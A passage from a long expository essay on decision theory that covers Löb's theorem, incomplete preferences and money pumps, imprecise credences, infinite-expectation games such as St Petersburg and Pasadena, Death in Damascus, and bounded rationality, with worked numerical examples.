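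The trouble arises because, in ordinary logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If there is a proof of S short enough for the program to find, the program takes the $5. The first half of S is then true because the program gets $5, and the second half is true because it doesn't take the $10. So if S is provable, S is true, and the program can prove this by examining its own code. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.

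Every line of the agent's proof is correct. Its mistake is to predict what taking the $10 would bring from a statement that is true only because the agent won't take it. A person certain of her own good sense could reason in a similar way: "I would leave the $10 only if something were wrong with it, and I am going to leave it, so something must be wrong with it."

This problem resembles FDT's difficulty with counterpossibles, but it involves no predictor and no second copy of the agent. One repair is to add a rule that if the program ever proves that it won't take an option, it must take that option at once. In idealised versions, a program with this rule never finds such a proof if its proof system is sound, and the argument for taking the $5 fails. The drawback is that the program would do anything, however terrible, if it found a proof that it wouldn't. Another repair is to make the program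 occasionally choose at random, so that it can never be certain which note it will take. But taking the $10 by accident may turn out differently from taking it on purpose, as it did for the agent who blamed a cosmic ray.

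## Cases with no best action or more than one

Even when an agent's credences, utilities, options and decision rule are all fixed, f may still not return a single act. This is often harmless. When the walker's two options tie at a 50% chance of rain, f can return both and she may toss a coin. If someone then offered her a penny to leave the umbrella at home, she would leave it, because any improvement, however small, breaks a tie.

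### Incomplete preferences

A small improvement to one option would break a tie, but it leaves many hard choices unresolved. Suppose someone has two job offers, in Lisbon and in Oslo, each paying €60,000. Her friends live in Lisbon, the work in Oslo is more interesting, and she prefers neither job to the other. If she were indifferent between them, an extra €500 from the Lisbon firm would make her prefer that job. But she finds the choice just as hard at €60,500, so she was not indifferent. This is the small-improvement argument that people's preferences can be incomplete. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, says that such a person has a *preferential gap* between the two options.

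A sceptic can reply that she has an exact preference but doesn't know what it is. Then f has a single value that she can't find. But if the gap is real, no single utility function represents her preferences, and U has to be a *set* of utility functions, some of which rank Lisbon higher and some Oslo. She prefers one job to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. The natural rule is then *maximality*, which lets her choose any option unless she prefers another available option to it. If Lisbon at €60,500 is available, she may not choose Lisbon at €60,000, but she may still choose Oslo.

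This set can contain options even when her preferences have gaps. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Richard Bradley (2015) argues that rationality requires only that no chain of "at least as good as" comparisons that includes a strict preference leads back to its starting point. Preferences need not be complete or transitive. Bradley proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a choice rule closely related to maximality to return at least one option.

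A problem arises when she has to choose more than once. She holds the Lisbon offer at €60,000, and a recruiter offers to swap it for Oslo, which she may accept. The recruiter then offers to swap Oslo for Lisbon at €59,000. She may accept that too, because a €1,000 pay cut is too small to make her prefer Oslo. She ends up with the job she started with at a lower salary, although both choices were permissible.

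Gustafsson thinks her mistake was the first swap. Nothing it could lead to was better by her lights than what she had, and one thing it could lead to was worse, so she should have declined as a precaution. But a recruiter who knows that she takes this precaution can exploit it. He makes her up to four offers and stops as soon as she accepts one:

1. Lisbon at €59,000
2. Lisbon at €58,000
3. Oslo at €60,000
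4. Oslo at €59,000

If she declines all four offers, she keeps Lisbon at €60,000. But she knows she might accept the fourth, so she should take the third rather than risk getting Oslo for €1,000 less. Declining the second offer therefore leads to Oslo at €60,000. She has a gap between that and Lisbon at €58,000, so she might accept the second offer. To avoid this risk, she should take the first, which leaves her in Lisbon with €1,000 less than if she had declined every offer.

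An obvious remedy is for her to remember what she has turned down. She could pick a plan at the start that is no worse than any other available plan, and then stick to it. If she had swapped Lisbon at €60,000 for Oslo, she would refuse to swap back for less. Gustafsson objects that the original offer is a sunk cost once it has gone. This objection relies on the same premise about decision trees as the argument against cyclic preferences, but the premise is easier to reject here because the job-seeker only has to choose one permissible option over another, whereas the person with cyclic preferences had to turn down something she preferred.

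A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a forum post about such plans, objected that an agent who chooses a plan at the start will then act as though her preferences were complete. That may be so, but her preferences did not determine which plan she chose. f can therefore return a set for a single choice between Lisbon and Oslo. For a series of choices, f also needs a record of the options she has turned down, or it has to be applied to whole plans.

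There is also some dispute about which options belong in the set. Suppose a coin toss has decided which of two sealed envelopes holds the Lisbon contract and which holds the Oslo contract, and someone adds €500 to the left envelope. She has no preference between Lisbon with the €500 and Oslo without it, nor between Oslo with the €500 and Lisbon without it. So whichever way the coin fell, she doesn't prefer what is in the left envelope. Yet the left envelope gives her the same chance of each job as the right one, and more money. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that she must take it. Maximality gives the same answer if she compares the envelopes by expected utility, because the left envelope has the higher expected utility on every utility function in her set.

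### Imprecise credences

Credences can have gaps as well. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to say how confident one should be that the next object will be toothpaste. Many philosophers hold that no single number fits this evidence and that the credence should be a range, say from 10% to 80%. On this view, P is a set of probability functions.

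Maximality carries over to this case. As the forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* explains, the agent prefers one option to another if and only if its expected value is higher under every probability function in her set. But maximality has rivals. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, contrast it with two of them, and a choice between three prizes illustrates the difference:

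| | Expected value if toothpaste is 10% likely | Expected value if toothpaste is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| $100 if it is toothpaste | 10 | 80 |
| $100 if it is not | 90 | 20 |
| $40 for certain | 40 | 40 |

Under maximality she may take any of them, because none beats another throughout the range. *E-admissibility* requires an option to be best under at least one probability function in the set. It rules out the $40, since under every function one of the two bets has an expected value of at least $50. *Γ-maximin* requires the option whose lowest expected value is highest, so she must take the $40. All three rules agree with expected utility when the set contains a single function, so someone who accepts expected utility for precise credences still has to choose among the three.

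Elga thinks the whole approach fails. Let H be a proposition about which the agent's credence ranges from 10% to 80%. Someone offers her two bets, one straight after the other, and she knows in advance that both are coming:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | $15 |
| Bet B | $15 | −$10 |

Taking both bets guarantees her $5. An agent with a precise credence will always take at least one, because A is worth taking if her credence is below 60% and B is worth taking if it is above 40%. But an agent whose credence covers the whole range from 10% to 80% may turn down A and then B, and end up with nothing. Under Γ-maximin she *has* to turn down each bet if she considers them separately, since the lowest expected value is −$5 for A and −$7.50 for B. Elga considers it absurd that a perfectly rational agent could pass up a certain $5.

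A defender could adopt a stricter rule, such as betting according to the midpoint of the range. She would then pay at most $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. Elga replies that if her evidence is too vague to fix a credence of exactly 45%, it is odd for it to fix a maximum price of exactly $45.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The dispute resembles the one about the job-seeker. Once the agent has turned down A, she is comparing B only with nothing, and her credences permit her to accept or reject it. If she may consider what she turned down, or settle on a plan at the start, she can rule out rejecting both bets without deciding how likely H is. So imprecise credences, like incomplete preferences, are compatible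 with a set-valued f, provided that f's inputs include her earlier choices or plans.

### Endless improvement

Someone who may name any whole number and get that many days of good life has no best option, so f returns nothing. One response is to *satisfice*, which means choosing any option that is good enough. If 30,000 days would be enough, she may name 30,000 or any higher number, and f returns a set again. But the threshold is an extra input, because U's zero and unit are arbitrary and so U does not determine what counts as enough. She would also find it hard to explain why she stopped at 30,000, since she wants another day and could have got it just as easily by saying 30,001. Satisficing makes sense for someone who has to spend time searching for better options, but she does not have to search.

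Others keep the standard and conclude that every choice is irrational, so she is in a dilemma through no fault of her own. This view is hard to combine with a principle that Gustafsson uses for money pumps, on which preferences are irrational if they would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation. Together, the two claims imply that it is irrational to want ever more days of good life, which is hard to believe.

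An upper limit on her utilities would help only partly. If n days are worth 1 − 1/n, each extra day adds something but the total never reaches 1, so there is still no best number. But if she names a million, she misses out on at most a millionth of the scale, and it would be pedantic to call her irrational for that. When utility has no upper limit, then for any number she names and any amount of utility, some larger number would have given her at least that much more.

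Saying that f has no value here is accurate, but it leaves out that naming 3 is far worse than naming a billion. The view that every choice is irrational leaves this out too, unless its defenders add that some choices are more irrational than others. It would be better for f to return a ranking of the options, since a ranking can exist without a top. She would then know that higher numbers are better, but she would have to decide where to stop without help from f.

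### The St Petersburg game

A single option can also have infinitely many possible outcomes. In the St Petersburg game, which goes back to a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars. The expected payout is

½ · 2 + ¼ · 4 + ⅛ · 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum grows without limit, so it seems a player should pay any price for a single game, even though she has a 75% chance of winning $4 or less.

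In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramér suggested that extra money matters less the more one has. If the utility of money is the square root of the amount, the expected utility of the game is about 2.41, the same as the utility of $5.83. But this only solves the version with money. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains, the puzzle returns if the prizes are worth 2ⁿ units of utility, whatever they are.

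When games have infinite expected utility, f is still defined, but it gives poor advice. In Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game, the player always wins one unit more than in the St Petersburg game. Petrograd is plainly better, but both games have infinite expected utility, so f returns both as if tied. Colyvan proposes comparing two options state by state and averaging the differences, which puts Petrograd ahead by exactly 1. If we change Petrograd's prize for a first head on the hundredth toss to one unit less than St Petersburg's, Petrograd no longer dominates, but it is still ahead by nearly 1.

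Colyvan's method breaks down if some prizes are tickets to the St Petersburg game. Suppose one game awards such a ticket for a first head on the second toss, and another awards it for a first head on the third. The first game is better because a first head is more likely on the second toss than on the third. But the average difference between the games includes an infinite gain and an infinite loss, and infinity minus infinity is undefined.

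### The Pasadena game

Nover and Hájek, in *Vexing expectations*, found a game for which even an infinite answer is unavailable. Someone again tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes an odd number of tosses n, the player receives 2ⁿ/n units of utility, and if it takes an even number, she has to pay 2ⁿ/n. Multiplying each payoff by its probability, 1/2ⁿ, gives the series

1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + ⅕ − …

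In this order, the terms add up to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. But if two negative terms follow each positive one, as in 1 − ½ − ¼ + ⅓ − ⅙ − ⅛ + …, the same terms add up to half that.

One can reach any other total as well. To get 10, for example, one adds positive terms until the total passes 10, then negative terms until it drops below 10, and keeps alternating this way. The remaining terms are always enough to cross 10 again, because 1 + ⅓ + ⅕ + … and ½ + ¼ + ⅙ + … both grow without limit. Since the terms shrink toward zero, the total overshoots by less and less and settles at 10.

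The expected utility formula has no value for this game because it doesn't specify an order for adding up the states. Nover and Hájek use a story to argue against insisting on the order in which the tosses happen. The organisers have written each payoff on a card, drop the cards, and stack them in a different order, but the game is obviously still the same.

Colyvan has argued that the question whether to play is ill-posed. *Perplexing expectations* (2006) replies that it is well posed and that current decision theory leaves the answer indeterminate. This seems more natural, because we can describe the rules of the game completely and ask someone whether she wants to play. We can even compare its value with that of some other games. The Altadena game, which pays one unit more than Pasadena whatever happens, is clearly better, and Colyvan's method of averaging differences gives this result.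 But the method doesn't determine whether Pasadena is better than not playing, because the series of differences is then just the original series.

Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson argue that if f is partial and has no value for such games, it will also have no value for some ordinary choices. Suppose someone is choosing between pizza and Chinese food. If she gives even a tiny credence to the possibility that each choice will lead to a round of the Pasadena game, neither has an expected utility, so f is undefined for her choice of dinner. The same point weakens Richard Jeffrey's reply that anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is a liar because no bank could cover the prizes. The problem still arises if the player gives some credence to the possibility that the offer is honest.

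### Repairs

The best-known repair is to require that utilities be *bounded*, meaning that they stay between fixed upper and lower limits. If no prize in the St Petersburg game can be worth more than 2²⁰ units (about a million), the first twenty terms contribute 1 each and the rest contribute 1 in total, so the game is worth 21. With bounded payoffs, the Pasadena series also has the same sum whatever the order of its terms.

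The Continuity axiom gives this repair some support. If utilities are unbounded and Continuity applies to games with infinitely many prizes, some lottery between $1 and the St Petersburg game must be exactly as good as $2. But any chance of playing the game has infinite expected utility, so every such lottery is better than $2. An agent whose preferences cover these games must therefore give up either Continuity or unbounded utility. The problem does not arise in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, because it covered only a finite set of outcomes.

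Bounded utility is reasonable enough for money, but less so for someone who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible, because it implies that beyond some number, further deaths would hardly matter to her. Requiring bounded utility thus makes f defined for every gamble by restricting the goals it can serve, which is a problem if f was supposed to be the same function whatever one's goals are.

Another approach is to ignore very small probabilities. In 1777 Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, because he took that to be roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which such a man disregards. Only the first thirteen outcomes of the St Petersburg game are more likely than that, so the game would be worth about 13. But every possible order of a shuffled pack of cards is far less likely than 1 in 10,000, and one of them is bound to occur. Nicholas Smith therefore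 lets the threshold vary from one lottery to another. He argues that decision theory can't demand infinite precision, so an agent *may* ignore sufficiently unlikely outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this permits her to refuse to pay an enormous price for the St Petersburg game but doesn't require her to. Buchak's risk-weighted utility doesn't avoid the problem by itself. With r(p) = p², small chances count for much less, but the problem returns if the prizes are made large enough.

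Kenny Easwaran's solution applies only to games like Pasadena. If someone commits in advance to a large enough number of plays, her average winnings per play are almost certain to be close to ln 2, so ln 2 is a fair price. Paul Bartha has described a similar game in which the average doesn't converge even in this sense. It is also unclear why the average should matter to someone who will play only once, as it was with the old argument from repetition.

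Of these repairs, only a bound on utility gives every gamble a definite value, but it still leaves no best action for a player who may name any number. If we reject the bound, it is better to let f compare options wherever a method such as Colyvan's can, and leave it undefined elsewhere. This is more useful than an f that is undefined whenever an expectation is missing, though the gaps may be large.

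### Death in Damascus

In the remaining case everything is finite and each option has a definite expected utility. A man in Damascus learns that he has an appointment with Death at midnight. He can stay where he is or go to Aleppo, and he will survive if Death is waiting in the other city. Death has already predicted where he will be, and such predictions are right 90% of the time. Survival is worth 1 and dying is worth 0.

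Under CDT, the man holds Death's location fixed while he compares the two cities, so he needs a credence about where Death is. This depends on what he thinks he himself will do. Let q be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. Death is in Aleppo with probability 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q, which gives

Aleppo: 1 − (0.1 + 0.8q) = 0.9 − 0.8q

Damascus: 0.1 + 0.8q

| Credence q that he will go to Aleppo | Aleppo | Damascus |
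|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The surer he is of going to one city, the better the other looks. For any q except 0.5, f returns a single city, but as soon as he decides to go there, q changes and f returns the other city.

Jeffrey's notion of *ratifiability* makes the difficulty precise. In the version that causal decision theorists use, an option is ratifiable if it has the highest expected utility when the agent supposes that he will take it. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable. If he supposes that he will go to Aleppo, however, Aleppo is worth 0.1 and Damascus 0.9, and the反 values are reversed if he supposes that he will go to Damascus. Neither option is ratifiable, so if f may return only ratifiable options, it returns nothing in this case.

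### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Brian Skyrms proposed treating deliberation as a process. The man starts with a credence q that he will go to Aleppo, works out the expected utilities, and shifts q towards the option that looks better. If q starts at 0.3, Aleppo looks better and q rises. If it starts at 0.9, Damascus looks better and q falls. If he makes each adjustment small enough, he ends up at q = 0.5, where the two cities look equally good and he has no reason to adjust q further.

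Arntzenius and Joyce both accept that rational deliberation can end in such an equilibrium rather than in a decision. Once the man sets off for Aleppo, he will have evidence that Death is there and will wish he had stayed. Arntzenius thinks this regret counts against the rationality of what the man did. Joyce disagrees, and holds that the man has used all the information available to him and may now pick either city. Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both positions because they think deliberation should settle on an option.

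It isn't obvious what the equilibrium consists of. Schwarz observes that Skyrms sometimes treats indecision as just having certain credences about what one will do. On that reading, no random process in the man's head selects a city for him, and he knows how confident he should be that he will go to Aleppo without knowing whether to go.

The equilibrium also leads to strange side bets. At q = 0.5 the man thinks he has an even chance of surviving, so he would pay up to $5.50 for a ticket that pays $11 if he survives. But nine out of ten people in his position die, so the ticket is worth $1.10 on average. The LessWrong article *Death in Damascus* attributes this objection to Yudkowsky, who put it to Joyce with a ticket costing $1. If Death never makes a mistake, that ticket never pays. Joyce could reply that the man will no longer want the ticket once he has picked a city and taken account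 of what his choice reveals, but by then he will no longer want to go to that city either.

Ahmed's objection involves a coin whose outcome Death can't predict. If the man lets the coin decide, he survives half the time instead of one time in ten, so it seems worth paying something to use it. But at q = 0.5 he already values each city at 0.5, so under CDT he won't pay even a small fee. *Dicing with death*, a blog post about the case, replies that Ahmed neglects how the probabilities change as the man deliberates. If he leans towards Damascus to save the fee, Aleppo starts to look better. This explains why he can't settle on a city, but in the only equilibrium the post finds, he is exactly undecided between the cities and certain not to toss the coin.

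*Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step*, a forum post, argues that the answer also depends on whether the man chooses a city or sets a probability of leaving, a detail that should make no causal difference. In its version Death is never wrong, survival is worth $1,000 and the journey to Aleppo costs $1. In Joyce's equilibrium, the man goes to Aleppo with probability 999/2000 and expects about $499.50. In fact he is certain to die and can only affect whether he wastes the dollar. Now suppose he instead sets a dial to some probability x of leaving, and a random process that Death can also predict picks the city. If he takes account of what each setting implies about where Death will be, a setting of x is worth −x dollars, so he should set the dial to 0 and stay. A causal decision theorist can object that this second calculation isn't causal. The post answers that Joyce's method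 already lets the man's beliefs about his own choice change his beliefs about Death.

### What other theories recommend

There is no instability under EDT. The man's chance of survival is 0.1 whether he goes to Aleppo or stays in Damascus, so the two cities tie and f returns both. If the journey has any disutility, he stays in Damascus, and he would give up as much as 0.4 to use the unpredictable coin. FDT gives the same figures, because Death's prediction varies with the output of the man's decision procedure. An updateless agent would first ask how Death decides whom to warn, since the agent's policy for responding to warnings might affect whether it gets one. The usual story leaves this out, so the decision problem is not fully specified for such an agent.

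The causal decision theorists David Barnett and Dmitri Gallow propose a different repair, based on *degrees* of ratifiability. The degree for Aleppo is the value of Aleppo minus the value of Damascus, both on the supposition that the man goes to Aleppo. If the journey lowers the value of going to Aleppo by 0.05, this is 0.05 − 0.9 = −0.85. The degree for Damascus, on the supposition that he stays there, is 0.1 − 0.85 = −0.75. This is higher, so he should stay, as he should under EDT and FDT. Jack Spencer objects that the proposal sometimes forbids an option that the agent will take and that, given that she will take it, has better prospects than any other.

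Removing instability altogether may also have drawbacks. *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* argues that a theory without instability has to give up a version of the sure-thing principle that orthodox CDT satisfies. Roughly, this version requires an agent to ignore any possibility that her choice doesn't affect and in which her two options are equally good. Rhys Borchert and Spencer also argue that solutions to instability are hard to reconcile with taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

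When the journey is free, returning a set containing both cities is a good answer. EDT, FDT and Joyce's version of CDT all return it, and the man loses nothing by picking either city. Returning nothing would be worse, because he has to be somewhere at midnight. The theories still value the options differently, with each city worth 0.1 under EDT and FDT and 0.5 at the causal equilibrium. This difference matters only if someone offers to sell him a ticket or a coin.

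## Agents that cannot compute the best action

Sometimes f returns exactly one option but can't guide the agent, because she can't work out in time which option it is. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, describes someone who has to choose between $100 and a closed box. According to a blackboard in front of her, the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is a certain number, say 7, and otherwise contains $200. If the digit isn't 7, she should take the box. The blackboard gives her all the information she needs to work this out, but hardly anyone could do it on the spot.

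She will probably treat the ten possible digits as equally likely. The box is then worth 0.9 × $200 = $180 to her, so she takes it. These credences seem sensible, but the standard theory doesn't allow them. In that theory, a state of the world is a complete and consistent description of how things might be. The 10,000th digit of √2 is the same in every such description, so the box contains $200 in every state, and her credence that it does has to be 1. The theory therefore covers only *logically omniscient* agents, who know every logical consequence of what they know.

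Savage wrote in 1967 that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if computing it cost more than the prize. He suspected that changing the theory to allow for such costs would lead to paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed adding impossible worlds, which would let the agent give some credence to a state in which the digit is 7. Lipman finds three difficulties with simply adding such states to Savage's theory. First, each extra state gives a limited agent many more acts to compare. Second, some of the states are very strange, since modelling a person who doesn't realise that 200 × 1 is 200 requires a state in which it isn't. Third, Savage's axioms concern what the agent would prefer after learning that certain states obtain, but nobody has sensible preferences conditional on learning that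 envelope A holds $10 more than B, B $10 more than C, and C $10 more than A.

Lipman avoids these difficulties by starting with ordinary states and deriving the impossible ones from the agent's preferences. If she takes the $100, for example, she must think the box might be empty, so the model includes a state in which it is. The model describes her choice but can't help her decide between the $100 and the box, because some set of impossible states fits either choice.

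*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, or *ARCHES* (2020), points out that an agent with limited computing power can't be expected to have credences that obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation. One alternative is Garrabrant's *logical inductor*, a reasoner whose credences come closer to satisfying those laws over time. The theory doesn't yet provide useful estimates of how much computation this takes.

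*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld 2023) considers agents who face a series of decisions, including bets on digits of π. Such an agent has to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that correctly predict high rewards. Oesterheld proves that these agents learn to value bets on random-looking digits at their expected reward. This supports the $180 valuation, at least for someone who has met a great many similar boxes. It offers less support for someone facing her first box, because a requirement to test hypotheses infinitely often allows almost any behaviour in the first million decisions.

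### Deciding how to decide

The woman with the box could also compute the digit before choosing. She would then have a 90% chance of learning that the box is full and taking it, and otherwise she would take the $100. That plan is worth 0.9 × $200 + 0.1 × $100 = $190, or $10 more than taking the box now. If she values the time the calculation would take at more than $10, she should take the box without calculating.

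Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, makes the same point about computer systems for medical diagnosis. Computing exact probabilities in a large network of linked symptoms and diseases is NP-hard, so no known method is always fast. When delay is harmful, a rough answer can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) notes that utilities can be hard to compute too, and that even when probabilities and utilities are both easy to compute, it can be hard to find the act that maximises expected utility.

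However, the $10 figure came from a calculation, and the woman would have to decide whether that calculation was worth doing. It took one line, but she may not know how long finding the digit would take or whether her calculator can handle it. She could look into this first, but she would then have to decide whether that was worth the time, and so on without end. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) puts the problem in symbols. If maximising U takes too much deliberation, the agent might maximise U − C instead, where C is the utility lost by deliberating. But maximising U − C also takes deliberation, and it is usually harder than maximising U.

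Lipman (1991) argues in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* that this regress can stop. The theorist modelling the agent works through the regress, so the agent doesn't have to. The theorist starts with the agent's possible actions and her first impression of how good each one is. The next level adds every procedure for finding out more before acting, such as computing the digit. The agent may also be unsure about those procedures, so another level adds ways of investigating them, such as buying a book of algorithms. The regress stops at a *fixed point*, a set of options that already contains every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about the options in it. The theorist can then assume that the agent picks whichever option looks best to her.

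To prove that a fixed point exists, Lipman has to limit how much a single computation can reveal, though the limit can be infinite. If there were a computation to answer every possible question about the states, there would be at least as many computations as sets of states. A set always has more subsets than members, so the agent's options, which include these computations, would always outnumber the states meant to capture her uncertainty about those options.

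The proof also needs levels beyond those numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A procedure that investigates something at the first level, then something at the second, and so on forever doesn't belong to any numbered level. Lipman therefore adds levels after all the numbered ones, and more after those, and proves that this transfinite sequence reaches a fixed point if it is long enough. The numbered levels are enough if each computation has finitely many possible results and reveals finitely many things, and if there is a limit on the number of steps. Real people presumably meet all these conditions.

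So we can consistently describe an agent as limited and as choosing the procedure she considers best. This is useful to economists but much less useful to the agent, because the proof doesn't show how to construct the fixed point and takes her impressions as given, however wrong they are. If she has the impression that computing the digit takes five seconds, she will start computing. In terms of f, Lipman enlarges A to include procedures and P to include the agent's impressions of them, and the agent has to supply both.

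Her impressions can also depend on how the problem is presented. Lipman imagines an agent with 45,000 strategies, where the second dominates the first. She would probably notice this and avoid the first strategy. If the second were listed in row 20,000 instead, she might not notice. The two lists are logically equivalent, so a function that treats equivalent descriptions alike can't describe her choices.

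### When time runs out

Ortega and colleagues conclude from the regress that an agent can never take full account of its own limits. They imagine an agent that tries to maximise U until something interrupts it at a moment it didn't foresee. To an observer, the agent seems to have been weighing utility against the effort of deliberating.

They measure this cost by how far deliberation moves the agent's choice probabilities away from its prior probabilities p₀, the ones with which it would have chosen before thinking. The probabilities p after deliberation are those that maximise

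Σ p(a) · U(a) − (1/β) · Σ p(a) · log(p(a)/p₀(a))

The first sum is expected utility and the second measures the change from p₀ to p. The number β sets the exchange rate between utility and information. The solution is that p(a) is proportional to

p₀(a) · exp(βU(a))

Suppose an agent has two options with utilities 1 and 0, equal priors and β = 2. The better option gets weight 0.5 × e², or about 3.69, and the worse one gets 0.5. The agent therefore chooses the better option with probability 3.69/4.19, or about 88%.

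| β | Chance of choosing the better option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 99% |

As β grows, the rule approaches ordinary maximisation. At β = 0, the agent doesn't deliberate and follows its prior. The prior also affects choices between these extremes. For example, if the better option has a prior probability of 10%, the agent chooses it only 45% of the time at β = 2.

The optimal rule under the formula above picks the worse of two options 12% of the time. It scores 0.72, compared with 0.65 for always choosing the better option and 0.5 for tossing a coin. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that a rule is only ever optimal relative to some objective, and that one can find an objective to fit any behaviour.

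The rule is easier to defend when there are too many options to examine. An agent can follow it by drawing an option at random from p₀ and accepting it with probability exp(β(U − U\*)), where U is the option's utility and U\* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws again. In the example, it always accepts the better option and accepts the worse one 13.5% of the time, so it needs about 1.8 draws on average. With a million options, it would need no more draws if good options were just as common. This is a form of satisficing, which makes sense here because searching takes effort.

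But the procedure assumes that the agent can quickly work out the utility of any option it draws. The rule therefore accounts for the effort of searching through options but not the effort of evaluating one, so it doesn't help the woman with the box. Its measure of search cost is also open to question, because it makes the cost proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws. A search expected to take 1,000 draws costs only one and a half times as much as one expected to take 100, whereas it would cost ten times as much if every draw had the same cost. Ortega and colleagues derive the logarithmic measure from the assumption that the costs of successive stages of a search add up in a certain way.

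The rule adds β and p₀ to the inputs of f. An observer might estimate them from an agent's past choices, but it is harder to say what they should be for someone who wants advice. The value of β also depends on the unit of utility, which is arbitrary, so whoever supplies β has to fix a unit first. If we write the same preferences with utilities of 10 and 0 and leave β at 2, the agent almost never makes a mistake.

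### Choosing a program instead of an act

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, look for the best program rather than the best action. They observe that a chess program could find the right move by searching every line of play to the end, but this might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and the program would lose on time. The ideal agent function, which gives the best action after every possible sequence of perceptions, is therefore usually not *feasible*, meaning that no program on the agent's machine can produce its outputs soon enough.

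Their alternative is *bounded optimality*. Let M be a machine, E a class of environments with a probability for each, and V(l, M, E) the expected utility of running program l on M in those environments. The bounded-optimal program is

l\* = argmax V(l, M, E)

where l ranges over the programs that M can run. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 67,108,864 different programs. Most of them don't play chess at all, but at least one has the best expected results against a given population of grandmasters under tournament rules. So there is always a program that meets this standard.

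Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with a machine that reads the postcode on a letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three methods of reading, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and are right 20%, 50% and 70% of the time. If the next letter always arrives after 6 seconds, the best program runs the 5-second method and gets half the letters right. It never runs the 7-second method, which would finish too late, or an ideal analysis of the handwriting, which might take an hour.

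Now suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the first 10 seconds, and the machine then acts on the best method it has completed:

| Program | Expected share of letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| 2-second method only | 16% |
| 5-second method only | 25% |
| 7-second method only | 21% |
| 2-second method, then 5-second method | 25% |
| 2-second method, then 7-second method | 21% |

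For example, the fourth program has finished only the first method between seconds 2 and 7, and both from second 7 onwards, so it scores 0.5 × 20% + 0.3 × 50% = 25%. The two best programs in the table tie, and neither runs the 7-second method. Adding that method at the end would make no difference, because it would never finish in time. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter and found that, at six letters a minute, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network with the same computing power.

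This approach avoids the regress for the agent, because a program can be the best one for its machine without computing that it is. But somebody has to find that program, and Russell and Subramanian admit that they can't yet identify the best chess program for the eight-megabyte computer. This is reasonable for a mail sorter, since a designer can search once and the machine then sorts millions of letters. A person has no designer to do the search, so bounded optimality is more useful for judging how she decides than for guiding her decisions.

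Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, argues that we should pay at least as much attention to whether someone's way of thinking was rational as to whether the resulting belief was. Nobody would call a person irrational for failing to lift a five-ton boulder, and Thorstad thinks limits on thinking deserve the same treatment. If bounded and ideal rationality are two compatible standards, f can stay as it is, but we need a second function beside it. If they are rival accounts of a single standard, as Thorstad leans towards thinking, f was wrong. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) similarly suggests that we may have to judge AI agents' decisions by the information, time and resources they had.

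Either way, M and E become inputs. For a mail sorter, M is on the specification sheet. A person's M is less clear, since it could include or leave out her tiredness, her pocket calculator and the mathematics she has forgotten since school. The choice can matter a great deal, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation. Unlimited reasoners who play a known number of rounds defect in every one. But Abraham Neyman's theorem shows that if the players' memories are small enough compared with the number of rounds, they can reach an essentially cooperative equilibrium.

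Choosing E is harder. If E contains only the box in front of the woman, the best program is "take the box", with no calculation, and she would meet the standard by taking it on a whim. If E contains a box for each of the ten possible losing digits, the best program depends on how long it takes to compute the digit. Thorstad points out that performance in a single case is largely luck, so we should look at a range of similar problems. That is surely right, but we still have to decide which problems count as similar.

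Russell and Subramanian do show that a designer can leave the letters' arrival times out of the specification by using a machine four times as fast. Their "universal" program runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, in turn, until it receives a signal that time is up. On the faster machine, it does at least as well as the best program for any particular pattern of deadlines does on the original machine.

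### A prior over every computable environment

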